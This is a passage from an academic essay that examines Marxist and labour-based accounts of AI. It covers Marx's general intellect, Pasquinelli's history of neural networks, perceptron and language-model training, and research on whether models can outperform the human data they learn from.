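He is a little hard on Marx here. Near the end of the Fragment, Marx describes a person, developed by free time, "in whose head exists the accumulated knowledge of society". So Marx's account did include knowledge in living people, even if he never worked out how it relates to the knowledge in machines.

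Like Virno, Antonio Negri emphasises the living cooperation of workers, but he credits Marx with foreseeing its importance. Negri (2019), in *The Appropriation of Fixed Capital*, builds on the same page of the Fragment, where Marx speaks of "this fixed capital being man himself". Negri takes this to mean that workers can absorb fixed capital back into their minds and bodies, and that digital workers increasingly organise their cooperation without a boss. Negri reads a lot into the phrase. Marx is saying that, from the standpoint of production, giving people free time to develop can be regarded as producing fixed capital, because they return to work more productive.

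Negri's example of a machine is PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages. It counts the links to a page and gives more weight to links from pages that rank highly. Each link is a small judgement by a person, and PageRank keeps collecting these judgements as people make them. Negri concludes that such a machine only seems intelligent and in fact keeps absorbing human intelligence. This is a fair description of PageRank but weak evidence about machines in general. PageRank combines people's judgements of existing pages, whereas a trained language model can answer a question nobody has asked before, with no new human input except the question.

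Virno's claim about language and abstraction has become less convincing. Chen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Realization of General Intelligence*, points out that intelligent machines are reproducing the activities Virno reserved for human beings. Chen calls AI the "contemporary objectified form of general intellect" and thinks that the general intellect came from people but does not belong only to them. Chen still sees the body as the main difference between humans and AI, one that gives humans an advantage that is "long-standing, though not eternal". Chen leaves open whether AI could become a subject in its own right.

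Virno illustrates the faculty with a speaker who draws on language to make statements that are new each time. Language models also produce new statements, which counts against a follower of Virno who answers that a model learns from the works of thought and so never acquires the faculty. The follower could also define the general intellect as the abilities of living people. No machine could then have it, whatever the machine was able to do.

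### A foundation model as general intellect

Several Chinese Marxists apply these terms to large models. Xiao (2024), in an article on large models and Marx's theory of objectified labour, says that these models contain society's general intellect, and that their ability to learn blurs the line between past and living labour. Wen (2025), in *From Large Industry to Large Models*, denies that a model is an autonomous technical subject and describes it as objectified labour, a tool that capital uses to reorganise work for profit. Xiao is right that Marx's image of rusting iron poorly describes something that improves with training. But a model doesn't become living labour by adjusting its parameters, because it isn't a person at work.

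How much of the general intellect does such a model really hold? In the Fragment, Marx says that the powers of social production exist "not only in the form of knowledge" but also as organs of social practice. His idea therefore covers working arrangements as well as things that people know. A present-day glassworks shows the difference:

| Part of social knowledge | Example at the glassworks | What a foundation model has of it |
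|---|---|---|
| Text and images | Manuals, chemistry papers, photographs of faulty bottles | A great deal, if it was in the training data |
| Code | Programs that control the furnace | A great deal, and it can write more |
| Unwritten skill | The blower's feel for when the glass is ready | Traces, such as descriptions and videos |
| Institutions | Employment contracts, safety law, apprenticeships | Descriptions of the rules |
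| Current cooperation | Who is on shift and what broke this morning | Nothing, until someone supplies it |

Even the recorded part is uneven, because some people publish far more than others. Thompson's complaint about the people society had shut out of knowledge applies here too. Calling a foundation model the general intellect is therefore an exaggeration, although it holds more recorded knowledge than any person could learn.

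The model lacks these parts for different reasons. Unwritten skill is partly a gap in the records, which cameras and sensors can narrow. Neither a model nor a person could contain an institution. An employment contract binds people because courts and employers act on it. The glassblower relies on courts that exist outside her, and an AI agent could do the same. Current cooperation requires taking part, and an agent with access to the works' messages could do so, for example by reading about this morning's breakdown and ordering the spare part. The gaps in the table therefore count against the claim that a model *is* the general intellect, but they don't show that a system that draws on the general intellect must be less capable than a person.

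### Knowledge without goals

In the Fragment and *Capital*, Marx does not describe the general intellect or the collective worker as a group mind in the full sense, with beliefs and aims of its own over and above those of its members. Some of his language suggests one, as when he writes of the "social brain" and gives the collective worker organs. But on the last page of the Fragment, he writes that the only subjects of social production are individuals, "but individuals in mutual relationships". In *Capital*, the owner represents to each worker the unity and will of their combined labour. At the glass furnace, the common purpose comes from the owner, and the five people making the bottles may not share it.

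Marx's phrase "general intellect" refers to what a society knows and can do. It is unrelated to Spearman's general intelligence factor, a statistical measure based on individual test scores.

In that sense society is already superhuman. Its scientists, engineers and glassblowers can together do far more than the cleverest person alive. But they want different things, and it takes firms, laws and meetings to coordinate them. A single AI agent can spend thousands of steps on one goal. The model inside it may have learned from much of the world's recorded knowledge, but its goal comes from another source, such as a user's instruction or the rewards that developers used in training. Humanity's pooled knowledge has no will for the agent to inherit, but the agent can still have goals, just as an engineer who learned from textbooks can have ambitions of her own.

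## How neural networks are said to encode social labour

A neural network learns from examples instead of following steps fixed in advance, so a division of labour can shape it only through its design or its training data. Pasquinelli argues that it does so through both. He traces the design of neural networks to the management and measurement of work, and he describes the data as a record of work. His claim about the data is much more convincing than his history of the design.

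### From the factory to Hayek's theory of mind

Pasquinelli's history begins with the problem of supervision. The master of a small workshop could watch the whole job and sketch it on one sheet of paper. By the end of the nineteenth century production had spread across countries, and businesses and governments needed telegraphs, statistics and eventually operations research (the mathematics of planning, developed in the military) to keep track of it. He thinks this changed the logic of automation. A simple assembly line and an ordinary computer program both work like a list of if–then rules, but such a list for a whole market or city, where everyone reacts to everyone else, would be impossibly long. Pasquinelli says "similar concerns" led researchers to study networks that organise themselves.

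This is suggestive, but the researchers were also trying to settle a dispute with Gestalt psychologists, which Omodeo summarises in *The Social Dialectics of AI*, a sympathetic review of the book. The Gestalt psychologists held that people see whole shapes instead of adding up separate points, and they doubted that a machine could do the same. The early theorists of machine intelligence wanted to prove them wrong, so recognising patterns became the standard test. They already had a model of the nerve cell as an on-off switch, which the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the mathematician Walter Pitts had published in 1943. Pasquinelli argues that McCulloch and Pitts based this model on electrical circuits rather than on nature. This is hard to confirm because their paper cites only works of logic, and even if he is right, basing a model on a circuit is different from basing it on the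 way work is divided in a workshop.

The economist Friedrich Hayek, best known for defending free markets, is a surprising figure in this history. In 1945 he argued that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people and that no planner could collect it, but that prices coordinate these people anyway. His book on psychology, *The Sensory Order* (1952), describes the mind in a similar way. No single nerve cell contains knowledge, but the network as a whole sorts the world into classes, in which two sensations are alike if they set off similar activity in the rest of the network.

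Hayek speculated about a machine that could do this sorting. In *How to Make a Class*, Pasquinelli sees this machine as a forerunner of the classifier, a program that assigns each input to a category. *The Future will not be Calculated* connects Hayek with the psychologist Donald Hebb and with Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron. All three thought a network could learn things that none of its members could learn alone.

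There is good evidence that Hayek influenced Rosenblatt, who acknowledged it. The connection between Hayek's theory of mind and the economy is less clear. Pasquinelli works backwards from Hayek's economics to his psychology, and says that the psychology served to support an ideological view of the market. But Hayek began to develop his theory of mind while he was an assistant in the laboratory of the neuropathologist Constantin von Monakow, as New Left Review mentions. That was in the winter of 1919–20, before he had published any economics. He may well have used his theory of mind to defend the market later, but this doesn't show that he derived it from the market, let alone from the factory.

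### Psychometrics and Spearman's general factor

Pasquinelli also connects labour to neural networks through psychometrics, the statistical measurement of mental abilities. He reasons that once employers have divided a job, they need to rank people by skill. Intelligence tests provided such a ranking, and Rosenblatt then built the statistics behind them into a machine. On this view, machine learning automates the methods psychologists had used to measure people.

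The English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. He explained this by a general factor, g, which every test measures to some extent, plus an ability specific to each test. Write xᵢⱼ for the score of person i on test j. Then

xᵢⱼ = λⱼgᵢ + eᵢⱼ

where gᵢ is the person's general ability, λⱼ is the test's "loading" (how strongly it depends on g), and eᵢⱼ is everything else. If all scores are on a standard scale and the leftover parts are unrelated to g and to each other, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. With a loading of 0.8 for vocabulary and 0.7 for arithmetic, the correlation should be 0.56. Psychologists work backwards from the correlations they observe to the loadings, and then estimate a person's g by a weighted sum of their test scores. Later psychologists, such as Louis Thurstone,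 used several factors and so treated each person as a point in a space of many dimensions.

A perceptron treats a picture in much the same way, as a long list of numbers to weigh and add up. Rosenblatt also knew these methods well, since his 1956 doctoral thesis was about a new technique for analysing many variables at once. So Pasquinelli has some reason to say that Rosenblatt drew on psychometrics and did not simply imitate the brain. Whether this has any bearing on labour depends on how the perceptron works.

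### The perceptron

Rosenblatt first described the perceptron in 1957, at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo. The best-known version captured images of simple shapes and letters with a 20-by-20 grid of light sensors. Fixed connections ran from the sensors to a layer of association units, each of which switched on if it received a strong enough signal. A response unit then produced the output.

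Let aᵢ be 1 if association unit i is on and 0 if it is off, and let vᵢ be the adjustable weight of its connection to the response unit. The perceptron answers +1 (say, "this is a T") if the sum of all the vᵢaᵢ is positive, and −1 ("this isn't a T") if it is negative. Rosenblatt (1962), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, describes several ways of training it. In the error-correction procedure, nothing changes after a right answer. After a wrong one, each weight changes as follows:

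vᵢ ← vᵢ + ηRaᵢ

Here R is the answer it should have given, +1 or −1, and η is the size of the step.

Suppose a perceptron has four association units with weights 0.4, −0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, and a picture of a T switches on all of them except the third. The sum is 0.4 − 0.9 + 0.2 = −0.3, so the perceptron outputs −1, which is wrong. A correction with a step of 0.2 changes the three active weights to 0.6, −0.7 and 0.4 and leaves the third at 0.3. The sum is now 0.3, and the perceptron classifies the picture correctly. The change may make it misclassify another picture, which will then lead to another correction. Rosenblatt proved that if any set of weights classifies every picture correctly, the procedure will find one after a finite number of corrections.

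Rosenblatt mainly took from statistics a way of reasoning about networks whose exact wiring is unknown. In *The Perceptron* (1958), he explains that most brain models of the time relied on symbolic logic, which requires a complete wiring diagram. He used probability instead and called his approach the theory of statistical separability. One of its main quantities is the chance that a unit that responds to one picture also responds to another. If this chance is high for two squares and low for a square and a circle, what the perceptron learns about one square will carry over to other squares but not to circles.

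He took the parts of the machine and the idea of how it learns from neurology and the psychology of the brain. The on-off units with a threshold come from McCulloch and Pitts. He followed Hebb, Hayek and others in assuming that the connections in a newborn brain are largely random and that activity changes them. He was also trying to explain Karl Lashley's finding that memories seem to be spread over large areas of the brain, so that no single injury removes one.

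Rosenblatt said that the work of Hebb and Hayek was the most suggestive for his theory. None of the 18 references in his 1958 paper is about psychometrics. In his 1962 book he insists that a perceptron is "first and foremost a brain model" and complains about newspapers that had announced a thinking Frankenstein's monster. This evidence counts against Levant, who in *Matteo Pasquinelli's The Eye of the Master* takes Pasquinelli's book to show that this kind of network was not an attempt to model the brain at all. It doesn't rule out an influence from psychometrics, because people often use mathematics they know without citing it.

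Even if Pasquinelli is right about psychometrics, an intelligence test gives a person a score but doesn't divide a job into parts, so the link to the division of labour is still missing. Mathematical methods also don't encode what they were first used for. Astronomers developed least squares to work out the orbits of comets and planets, but an economist who uses it to study wages isn't encoding anything about orbits.

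Pasquinelli sees the racial and class bias of AI systems as a mechanised repetition of the discrimination that came with intelligence testing, and Omodeo calls the reduction of the mind to measurable skills AI's "original sin". Intelligence testing does have an ugly history, but the training data explain the bias more simply. A network trained on prejudiced labels will repeat the prejudice, and the same mathematics can also be used for tasks where no such prejudice arises, such as telling oaks from pines.

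Pasquinelli also connects the perceptron with work by calling it an automation of the "labour of perception". The "eye of the master" in his book's title refers to supervision, such as a foreman watching the shop floor for problems. Reviewing the book for New Left Review, Rob Lucas calls this attempt to tie the perceptron to the division of labour "less well-developed" than the rest. He allows that Pasquinelli may be right at the most abstract level, since machines have long taken over the intelligence in people's work.

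Lucas's criticism seems right. Perceptrons might have taken over the work of military photo interpreters, as Pasquinelli's book reproduces examples from a 1961 article by Albert Murray about using perceptrons to classify targets in photographs. This explains why the US Navy might have wanted to pay for the research. But Rosenblatt didn't base his network on a study of how photo interpreters divided their work.

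### What a language model learns from

Present-day language models learn by predicting the next word, and the algorithm measures each prediction by its loss:

L = −ln p(w | x, θ)

Here p is again the probability the model gives to the author's actual next word. Suppose the text is "The glassblower took the pipe out of the" and the next word is "furnace". If the model gives "furnace" a probability of 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. With a probability of 0.5 the loss is about 0.69, and with a probability of 1 it is zero. Training lowers the average loss over a very large number of such predictions.

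The model gets its probabilities from a score for each possible word. To reduce the loss, the algorithm raises the score of the right word in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.8 here, and lowers the score of every other word in proportion to the probability it received. If "water" had a probability of 0.5, its score goes down by 0.5 times the size of the step. The algorithm then works back through the layers of the network to find how to change each parameter. The perceptron's cruder rule also corrected the weights according to the gap between its answer and the right one, but it adjusted only one layer.

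The formula contains only the words and the parameters. It has no term for who wrote the text, how long they took, what they earned or who gave them orders. If one person working alone had written all the training data, letter for letter, the same training run would produce the same model.

### Three meanings of "encodes labour"

To say that a neural network encodes social labour can mean at least three things:

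- **Origin:** people made the data.
- **Imitation:** the model reproduces patterns in people's work.
- **Structure:** the way the model is put together mirrors the way people divide the work.

Pasquinelli moves between claims about origin, imitation and structure without clearly signalling the change. Pasquinelli (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, or the Demonization of Mental Labor*, says that data represent labour and that statistical models represent collective intelligence. These could be claims about origin or imitation. Pasquinelli and Joler (2020), in *The Nooscope manifested*, go further and say that every training dataset is implicitly "a diagram of the division of human labour". Such a diagram would show who does what, so this is a claim about structure, or at least about data from which one could recover the structure.

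The claim about origin is true and important. In Pasquinelli and Joler's account of how a dataset is made, something produces the information, an instrument captures it, and people then organise it and often label it. Their example is ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled pictures that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began in 2006. Her team downloaded other people's pictures from the web, took the categories from WordNet, a dictionary-like database that other people had already compiled, and paid online workers a few cents per task to match the two. The labels included "failure, loser, nonstarter, unsuccessful person", which the workers applied to photographs of strangers.

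But a neural network doesn't necessarily imitate the labour that produced its training data. Pasquinelli and Joler write that "labour or phenomena" may produce the information in a dataset. A network trained on weather records, for example, depends on the labour of generations of observers who read thermometers and launched balloons, but it learns to predict the behaviour of the atmosphere, not that of meteorologists.

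The claim about imitation is much stronger for text. People wrote the words, often as part of their jobs, and the model can lower its loss only by learning regularities in what they wrote. It learns that a complaint usually gets an apology and that a programmer who sees a certain error message tends to make a certain change. There is too much text for the model to store it all. Pasquinelli and Joler give a comparison for images, in which the network Inception v3 takes up 92 megabytes and the pictures in ImageNet take up about 150 gigabytes, some 1,600 times as much. The network was trained to get the labels right, so it could drop most of what was in the pictures and keep the patterns that helped.

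These patterns are not always the ones people had in mind. When engineers at Google ran an image network in reverse to see what it had learned, its dumbbells had human arms attached, presumably because so many of the photographs showed someone lifting one. Language models learn from jokes, quarrels and love letters as well as from people's work. Pasquinelli and Joler deal with this by counting all social and cultural production as labour. By that definition, language models do imitate labour, but the claim then means only that they imitate things people do.

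The model is also trained mostly on finished work. A published report doesn't show that one person gathered the figures, another wrote the draft and a third cut it by half. Some of the training data does record how work was divided, for instance office emails and the comments programmers leave for each other. A model trained on such text can describe how an office divides its work, and developers can run several copies of it as a team, with one writing a program and another checking it. So a model can learn about a division of labour from its data without its own parts being organised that way.

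The labour theory of automation needs the structural claim to explain the design of neural networks, but this claim has the least support. Pasquinelli makes it when he calls models "homologous" to industrial machines, meaning that they share a form, and when he writes that a neural network "can best mirror, and therefore best capture, social cooperation". A neural network resembles a society in having many parts that influence each other, but an ant colony and a power grid also share this feature.

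Training does not support the idea, since engineers choose the arrangement of layers beforehand and can use the same one for many different tasks. Pasquinelli himself contrasts a loom or a lathe, whose parts can move in only a few ways, with a model that can drive a car, guide a robot arm or translate. Nobody could tell from an untrained network whether it will end up writing letters or reading X-rays, whereas a loom's parts show that it is for weaving. Rosenblatt proved that for any way of sorting the pictures on a grid of on-off sensors into two groups, a perceptron with enough association units has weights that will do it. His construction needs one unit for every possible picture, so it is extremely inefficient, as he says. If the same arrangement can do every sorting task, it can't owe its form to any one of them.

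The best case for the structural claim would be models that engineers have split into parts called "experts", with a switch that sends each word to only a few of them. This resembles a division of labour, but the engineers did it to reduce computation, not to copy a workplace, and what each expert handles emerges in training. The parts of some trained model might still turn out to correspond closely to the occupations of the people who wrote its data. That would be interesting evidence for Pasquinelli, but somebody would have to examine the model and find the correspondence.

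### The automation of automation

Pasquinelli describes what is new about machine learning as "the automation of automation". Engineers used to design a machine by studying a task, working out its steps and finding a mechanism for each. Now a learning algorithm derives a model of the task from examples. He also calls this the automation of the labour theory of automation.

Babbage could design the Difference Engine because he understood the method of differences, which de Prony's workshop had used to compute its tables. If everyone had forgotten the method, the formulas and the workshop, and only the finished tables had survived, Babbage would have had to rediscover the mathematics before he could build anything. A learning algorithm could instead start with a flexible function full of adjustable numbers, compare its output with the tables, and keep reducing the error until the two agreed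 closely. Nobody would have to know how the workshop had divided its work, or even that it had existed. The resulting function might get from input to output by a method that had nothing in common with the workshop's.

People still choose the kind of network, collect the examples and decide what counts as an error. But they no longer break the task into steps that a mechanism can perform, which was the part of the job that interested Babbage.

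Alan Turing anticipated part of this idea in a 1947 lecture that Pasquinelli quotes. Turing divided the people around an early computer into masters, who wrote its programs, and servants, who fed it with cards. He expected the computer to take over from both. The masters were at risk because once a technique becomes "at all stereotyped", someone can program the computer to carry it out by itself. Turing joked that they might protect their jobs with mystery and "well chosen gibberish". In this passage he assumed that a technique had to become routine before a computer could take it over. Marx made the same assumption when he wrote that a mechanism could step in once the workers' operations had become mechanical enough. A computer that learns from examples does not need the technique to become routine first, at least where there are enough examples.

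The phrase describes machine learning well but poses a difficulty for the theory. If an algorithm can find its own way of doing a task, the division of labour need not come before automation, and a job that nobody has ever divided can still be automated. Pasquinelli could answer that the algorithm still has to learn from what people have done. That is true of much machine learning, but this answer relies on human examples rather than on the division of labour.

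### Driving and translation

In the concluding chapter of his book, Pasquinelli gives a strict version of the theory, in which labour has to become "mechanical" on its own before machinery replaces it. He calls this an old, forgotten principle. Driving, his favourite example, is a good test of it.

One driver does the whole job, with no division into separate workers for steering, braking and watching for cyclists. Nor has driving become mechanical in the way that folding envelopes did. Pasquinelli's 2018 essay emphasises this, noting that driving in Mumbai differs from driving in Oslo and that the unwritten local customs are the hardest part to automate. Yet a network can learn to steer from recordings of people driving. In the early 1990s, Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University trained a small network, ALVINN, to follow a road using a few minutes of human driving. Each example paired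 a camera picture with the position of the steering wheel, without any instruction to find the edge of the road first. If the driver had turned the wheel 10 degrees to the left and the network's output was 4 degrees, the algorithm would adjust the parameters to reduce the 6-degree error.

Many engineers of self-driving cars divided the task, typically into recognising objects, predicting where they will go, planning a path and controlling the car. They chose this division to suit their teams and software, and drivers had never worked that way. In a 2025 review of Pasquinelli's book, Lara Marziali takes his theory to require that someone break down the driver's mental operations to transfer them to algorithms. That describes such cars fairly well, but a network that learns directly from whole performances of the task doesn't need the breakdown.

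Driving partly fits Pasquinelli's argument, because drivers coordinate with each other. At a narrow bridge, one waits while the other crosses, and both know whose turn it is from a rule or a local habit. This arrangement existed before the machine, and a car that learns from recordings made in Mumbai will pick up Mumbai's version of it. Pasquinelli is right that driving is a social activity and that a network can capture some of what makes it social. But taking turns at a bridge is a shared custom that doesn't split the work of driving into simpler jobs, and that kind of split is what Babbage meant by the division of labour and what made his machines possible.

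Translation is an even clearer case because the work often was divided. In a large institution such as a parliament, one person may translate a speech, a second revise the translation and a third check the terminology. Developers have used the published records of bilingual and multilingual parliaments as training data for decades, but these records contain only the original speech and the final translation. The model learns to predict the translation word by word from the original, with the same kind of loss as before. Because the data don't show who did which part of the work, the model can't reproduce that division of labour.

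Earlier translation programs were closer to what Babbage described. Linguists wrote dictionaries and grammatical rules, and the program looked up the words, analysed the sentence and built a new one in the other language. The next generation of programs fits Pasquinelli and Joler's description of automatic translation as finding the most common sequences of words across bilingual texts. Neural networks, which take the whole sentence into account, then replaced those programs. At each stage, developers gave the machine fewer steps to follow and the translations improved, which contradicts the strict version of the theory.

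Driving and translation are human practices, and the networks learned them from people who were good at them. Like Marx's spinning machine, both are exceptions to the claim that people must divide the work before a machine can take it over. Pasquinelli can still fairly say that such machines take over skills that belong to many people.

### Kohlbry's objection and Pasquinelli's reply

Kohlbry (2024), in *Marc Kohlbry reviews The Eye of the Master*, similarly objects that the second half of the book is a history of ideas, covering cybernetics, Hayek and the brain. The kind of history Pasquinelli promises would instead show how a particular division of labour, in a factory or an office, served as the plan for modern AI. Kohlbry thinks Pasquinelli even undercuts himself by accepting that the form of AI comes from artificial neural networks. He finds the chapter on the perceptron interesting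 but says it doesn't "concretely explain" how social relations drive the development of machines.

Pasquinelli gives a concrete explanation for the Difference Engine, whose wheels were to do the additions assigned to the bottom tier of de Prony's workforce. He gives no comparable explanation for the perceptron, for which we know of a brain theory, some probability theory and a sponsor in the Navy. Tarnoff similarly objected to the jump from Victorian factories to American researchers.

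Pasquinelli replied in June 2024, and much of his reply is about politics and academic schools. He accuses Kohlbry of preferring theories that start from the form of value, meaning money and commodities, over those that start from labour, and says that the two belong together. He also says that the book is a "socio-technical" history and was never meant to include fieldwork among workers. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who wanted interviews, but Kohlbry also asked for a causal link between labour and the design of networks. Pasquinelli restates his thesis without supplying one.

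In the reply, Pasquinelli warns against a "logical fallacy" he finds in both labour theories and value theories, the reliance on isomorphism, or sameness of form. In the 1930s Franz Borkenau argued that the mechanical thinking of the scientific revolution came directly from the division of labour, and Henryk Grossmann objected that he had left out the economy and technology that lay between the two. Pasquinelli sees the same problem in Alfred Sohn-Rethel's later work, which connected the abstract ideas of Greek philosophy with the first coins, and in Seb Franklin's, which connects digital technology with the form of value. He says analogies are common at the beginning of a hypothesis but don't usually belong in the construction of a thesis.

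This is good advice, and it makes Pasquinelli's November 2025 lecture rather surprising. In it he says that labour, automation and the commodity seem to share a deep similarity, and in the next sentence that there is a "structural isomorphism" between them. He reasons that all knowledge consists of relations and that AI models can now encode relations of any kind, such as those between texts and images.

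Two things are strictly isomorphic if you can match their parts one to one so that the relations among the parts also match. The old envelope workshop and the envelope machine come close to this. The worker who folded the paper corresponds to the part that folds it, the worker who applied the gum to the part that applies it, and the paper passes from one to the next in the same order. Pasquinelli gives no such matching for a language model, and it is hard to think of one. Including the commodity makes a matching even harder to find, because it isn't clear what in a commodity would correspond to the worker who applied the gum. Being able to encode any relation doesn't make a model isomorphic to whatever it can encode, just as a sheet of paper isn't isomorphic to every machine that could be drawn on it.

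The warning and the lecture could be consistent if Pasquinelli objects only to using similarity as evidence of a cause. He could then point out that AI and the division of labour are alike, provided he had already shown by other means that the division of labour caused AI to take its present form. The lecture does appeal to AI's "genealogy" as well as to its architecture. But Lucas and Kohlbry find this causal history missing for neural networks, which leaves the lecture using similarity as evidence of a cause, as the reply says one can't. The problem predates the lecture, since the reply criticises thinking by "analogy or homology" and the book had already called AI models homologous to industrial machines.

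The two texts are inconsistent, and the reply is the better one. This matters for the question of superintelligence because, if a model had to have the same structure as some existing division of labour, one could try to argue that it could never do what no group of people is organised to do. Without that isomorphism, any such limit has to come from the examples the model learns from.

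## Whether a model is limited by the work it learned from

In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote that Babbage's Analytical Engine could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform" and had no pretensions to originate anything. The data route to the exclusion claim is a newer version of this idea, with examples in place of orders:

1. A model's abilities come from recorded human work.
2. Nothing that comes from recorded human work can exceed it.
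3. So no model can be superintelligent.

The premise about where the abilities come from is close to the claim about origin, which is true of any model trained on what people have written. The premise that sets a ceiling is doubtful, partly because "exceed" is vague. It could mean doing better than every person whose work the model learned from, using only what people already knew, or it could mean doing something nobody had managed. Superintelligence requires a great deal of the second, but the first is easier and helps to begin with.

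### How imitation can beat its sources

Suppose three judges each get 70% of cases right, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right in 0.7³ = 34.3% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%. So the majority is right 78.4% of the time, although no judge does better than 70%. With five such judges, the majority is right 83.7% of the time.

The gain depends on the judges making different mistakes. If they all learned from the same faulty textbook and always err together, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as each judge alone. The judges also have to be fairly good. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, which is worse than asking one of them.

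A model that learns from many people can take a vote of this kind without anyone arranging it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when this happens. They first proved that a model can't beat the best of its sources if it perfectly copies their mixture and each source contributes equally on every kind of question, because its average score is then the average of theirs.

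Developers can make a model choose its likelier answers more often by lowering a setting called temperature, written τ. The program raises each answer's probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose 40% of players find the right move in a chess position, and 10% choose each of six blunders. At a temperature of 1, the model finds the right move 40% of the time. At 0.5, the probabilities are squared, and the right move's share rises to 0.16 / (0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or about 73%. Close to zero, the model plays it almost every time. This works even though most players got the position wrong, because their mistakes were spread over six moves and the right move was still the most common choice.

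Zhang and colleagues tested this on about a billion games from the chess website Lichess. They trained three models only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The training data included the moves and result of each game, but not the rules. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 played at a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than those players.

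The researchers think this third model failed because its sources were too alike. A player rated 1000 is something like a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, so removing the mistakes helps a lot, but a player rated 1500 isn't a careless version of a much stronger one. The players' moves in common positions became less varied as the rating limit rose, which fits this explanation. The experiment refutes the ceiling as a general principle, but only at a level far below the best human players, since 1500 is the rating Lichess gives to newcomers. Zhang and colleagues warned that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

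A model can also outperform its sources without voting. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a network of facts about fictional people and places, had simulated experts write paragraphs about it, and trained a small language model, GPT-2, on the paragraphs. When each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. It could do so well because the experts' wrong answers were scattered, whereas the judges who were right 40% of the time had only two answers to choose from. If 20 experts name the right birthplace and the other 80 are spread across 50 wrong ones, the right one is easily the most common answer.

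In another test, the experts had specialities and shared many misconceptions about other subjects. The model could still do well if the experts wrote mostly about what they knew, as lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do. Abreu and colleagues also studied questions that none of the experts could answer. For example, one expert might know who someone's doctor is, and another might know where that doctor was born. A model that has learned both facts can work out where the person's doctor was born, which neither expert knew.

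A model that did all this perfectly would know law as well as the lawyers and cryptography as well as the cryptographers. No single person can do that, and combining the two would sometimes lead to discoveries. Still, its answers would follow from things people collectively already knew. A defender of the data route can therefore fall back on the weaker claim that a model can combine human work but can't go much beyond it.

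### AlphaGo Zero and learning from results

The board game Go provides a counterexample to the weaker ceiling. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after learning from millions of moves by human players. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It started with random moves, played against itself, and became stronger than AlphaGo within days.

At the centre of AlphaGo Zero is a neural network that takes a position and produces a probability pₐ for each move a, along with a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Before each move, the program uses the network to look ahead along the most promising lines. This search produces a better set of move probabilities, πₐ. When the game is over and the result z is known, the learning algorithm changes the network to reduce

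(z − v)² − Σ πₐ ln pₐ

The squared term measures how wrong the forecast was. The other is the same kind of loss that language models use, except that the target is the result of the program's own search instead of a human author's next word. If the network gave a move a probability of 10% and the search gave it 60%, training raises the network's figure towards 60%. Each improved network then makes the next search better.

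DeepMind later generalised the method in AlphaZero, which also learned chess. After nine hours of play against itself, it beat Stockfish, then the leading chess program, in a 100-game match, winning 28 games and drawing 72. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

These programs didn't learn from human games, so the argument from recorded examples doesn't apply to them. A defender of the argument can fairly answer that Go is a very limited setting, because the rules are complete, a computer can easily play millions of games, and everyone agrees on who won.

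Nick Land draws much larger conclusions from the AlphaGo series in *Primordial Abstraction*, where he treats it as a process of subtraction. In his account, AlphaGo Zero removed what people had learned about Go, and AlphaZero removed Go itself, since it could play any game with formal rules. Land thinks "intelligence and cognitive autonomy" are nearly the same thing, because a system becomes more intelligent as it needs fewer instructions to stay competent. He concludes that superintelligence is much easier to achieve than people suppose, because engineers mainly have to stop interfering.

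Land is right that "AI can only do what it is told" is a poor description of AlphaZero. But he is wrong that nobody had told the program anything about chess, because it had the rules, including what counts as winning. Since then, developers have built the most capable systems by adding human knowledge rather than subtracting it. They began by training them on an enormous amount of human writing, and nobody has made a general-purpose model of comparable ability starting from random moves.

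M. Beatrice Fazi's *Beyond Human* (2021) examines the abstractions a network forms, which are the patterns it uses to sort its inputs. A person may recognise a handwritten zero as an upright oval, while a network picks out complicated patterns of light and dark pixels that no programmer specified and that Fazi thinks no person could have come up with. In her account, AlphaGo Zero produced both its abstractions and its training games without relying on people for either. She considers human and machine abstraction incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure, and would rather call AlphaGo Zero's intelligence "non-human or inhuman" than superhuman.

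If Fazi is right, Pasquinelli's claim that AI imitates human cooperation fits AlphaGo Zero badly. Fazi's objection to the word "superhuman" is less convincing. A definition of superintelligence based on performance only requires comparing the results when two players play each other, even if nobody can compare how they think. The kind of autonomy Fazi describes also does not amount to operational autonomy, since a program can form strange abstractions and still do nothing except play Go when somebody starts it.

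### Checkable answers and self-made tasks

Language models learn from results too when developers train them by reward. If a computer can check the answers, people don't have to show the model how to solve a problem, but they usually still have to write the problem and its answer.

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the model also sets its own problems. Each task involves a short program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out one of the three from the other two. It may have to predict what a program will print, or write a program that turns the given inputs into the given outputs. Ordinary software runs the code to check that the task makes sense and that the answer is right.

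The model also earns a reward for setting useful tasks. If its own success rate on a task is r, the reward for setting that task is 1 − r, except that it is zero when r is 0 or 1. A task it solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, while one it always solves or never solves earns nothing. (Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the most to tasks that are barely solvable.)

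Training on these coding tasks raised the average mathematics scores of two mid-sized models by 10.9 and 15.2 points. Averaged across coding and mathematics, the method scored 1.8 points higher than earlier methods that had used tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) extends the approach to agents that operate software, again without tasks, demonstrations or reward labels written by people. Letting the model explore the software before it set a task, and adding subtasks, raised its score on one measure from about 5 to 43.

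The name *Absolute Zero* exaggerates. The models in question had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code, and the researchers chose the three kinds of task and the formula for the reward. People supply something at every stage of these systems:

| System | Where its examples come from | Who sets the tasks | What checks the result |
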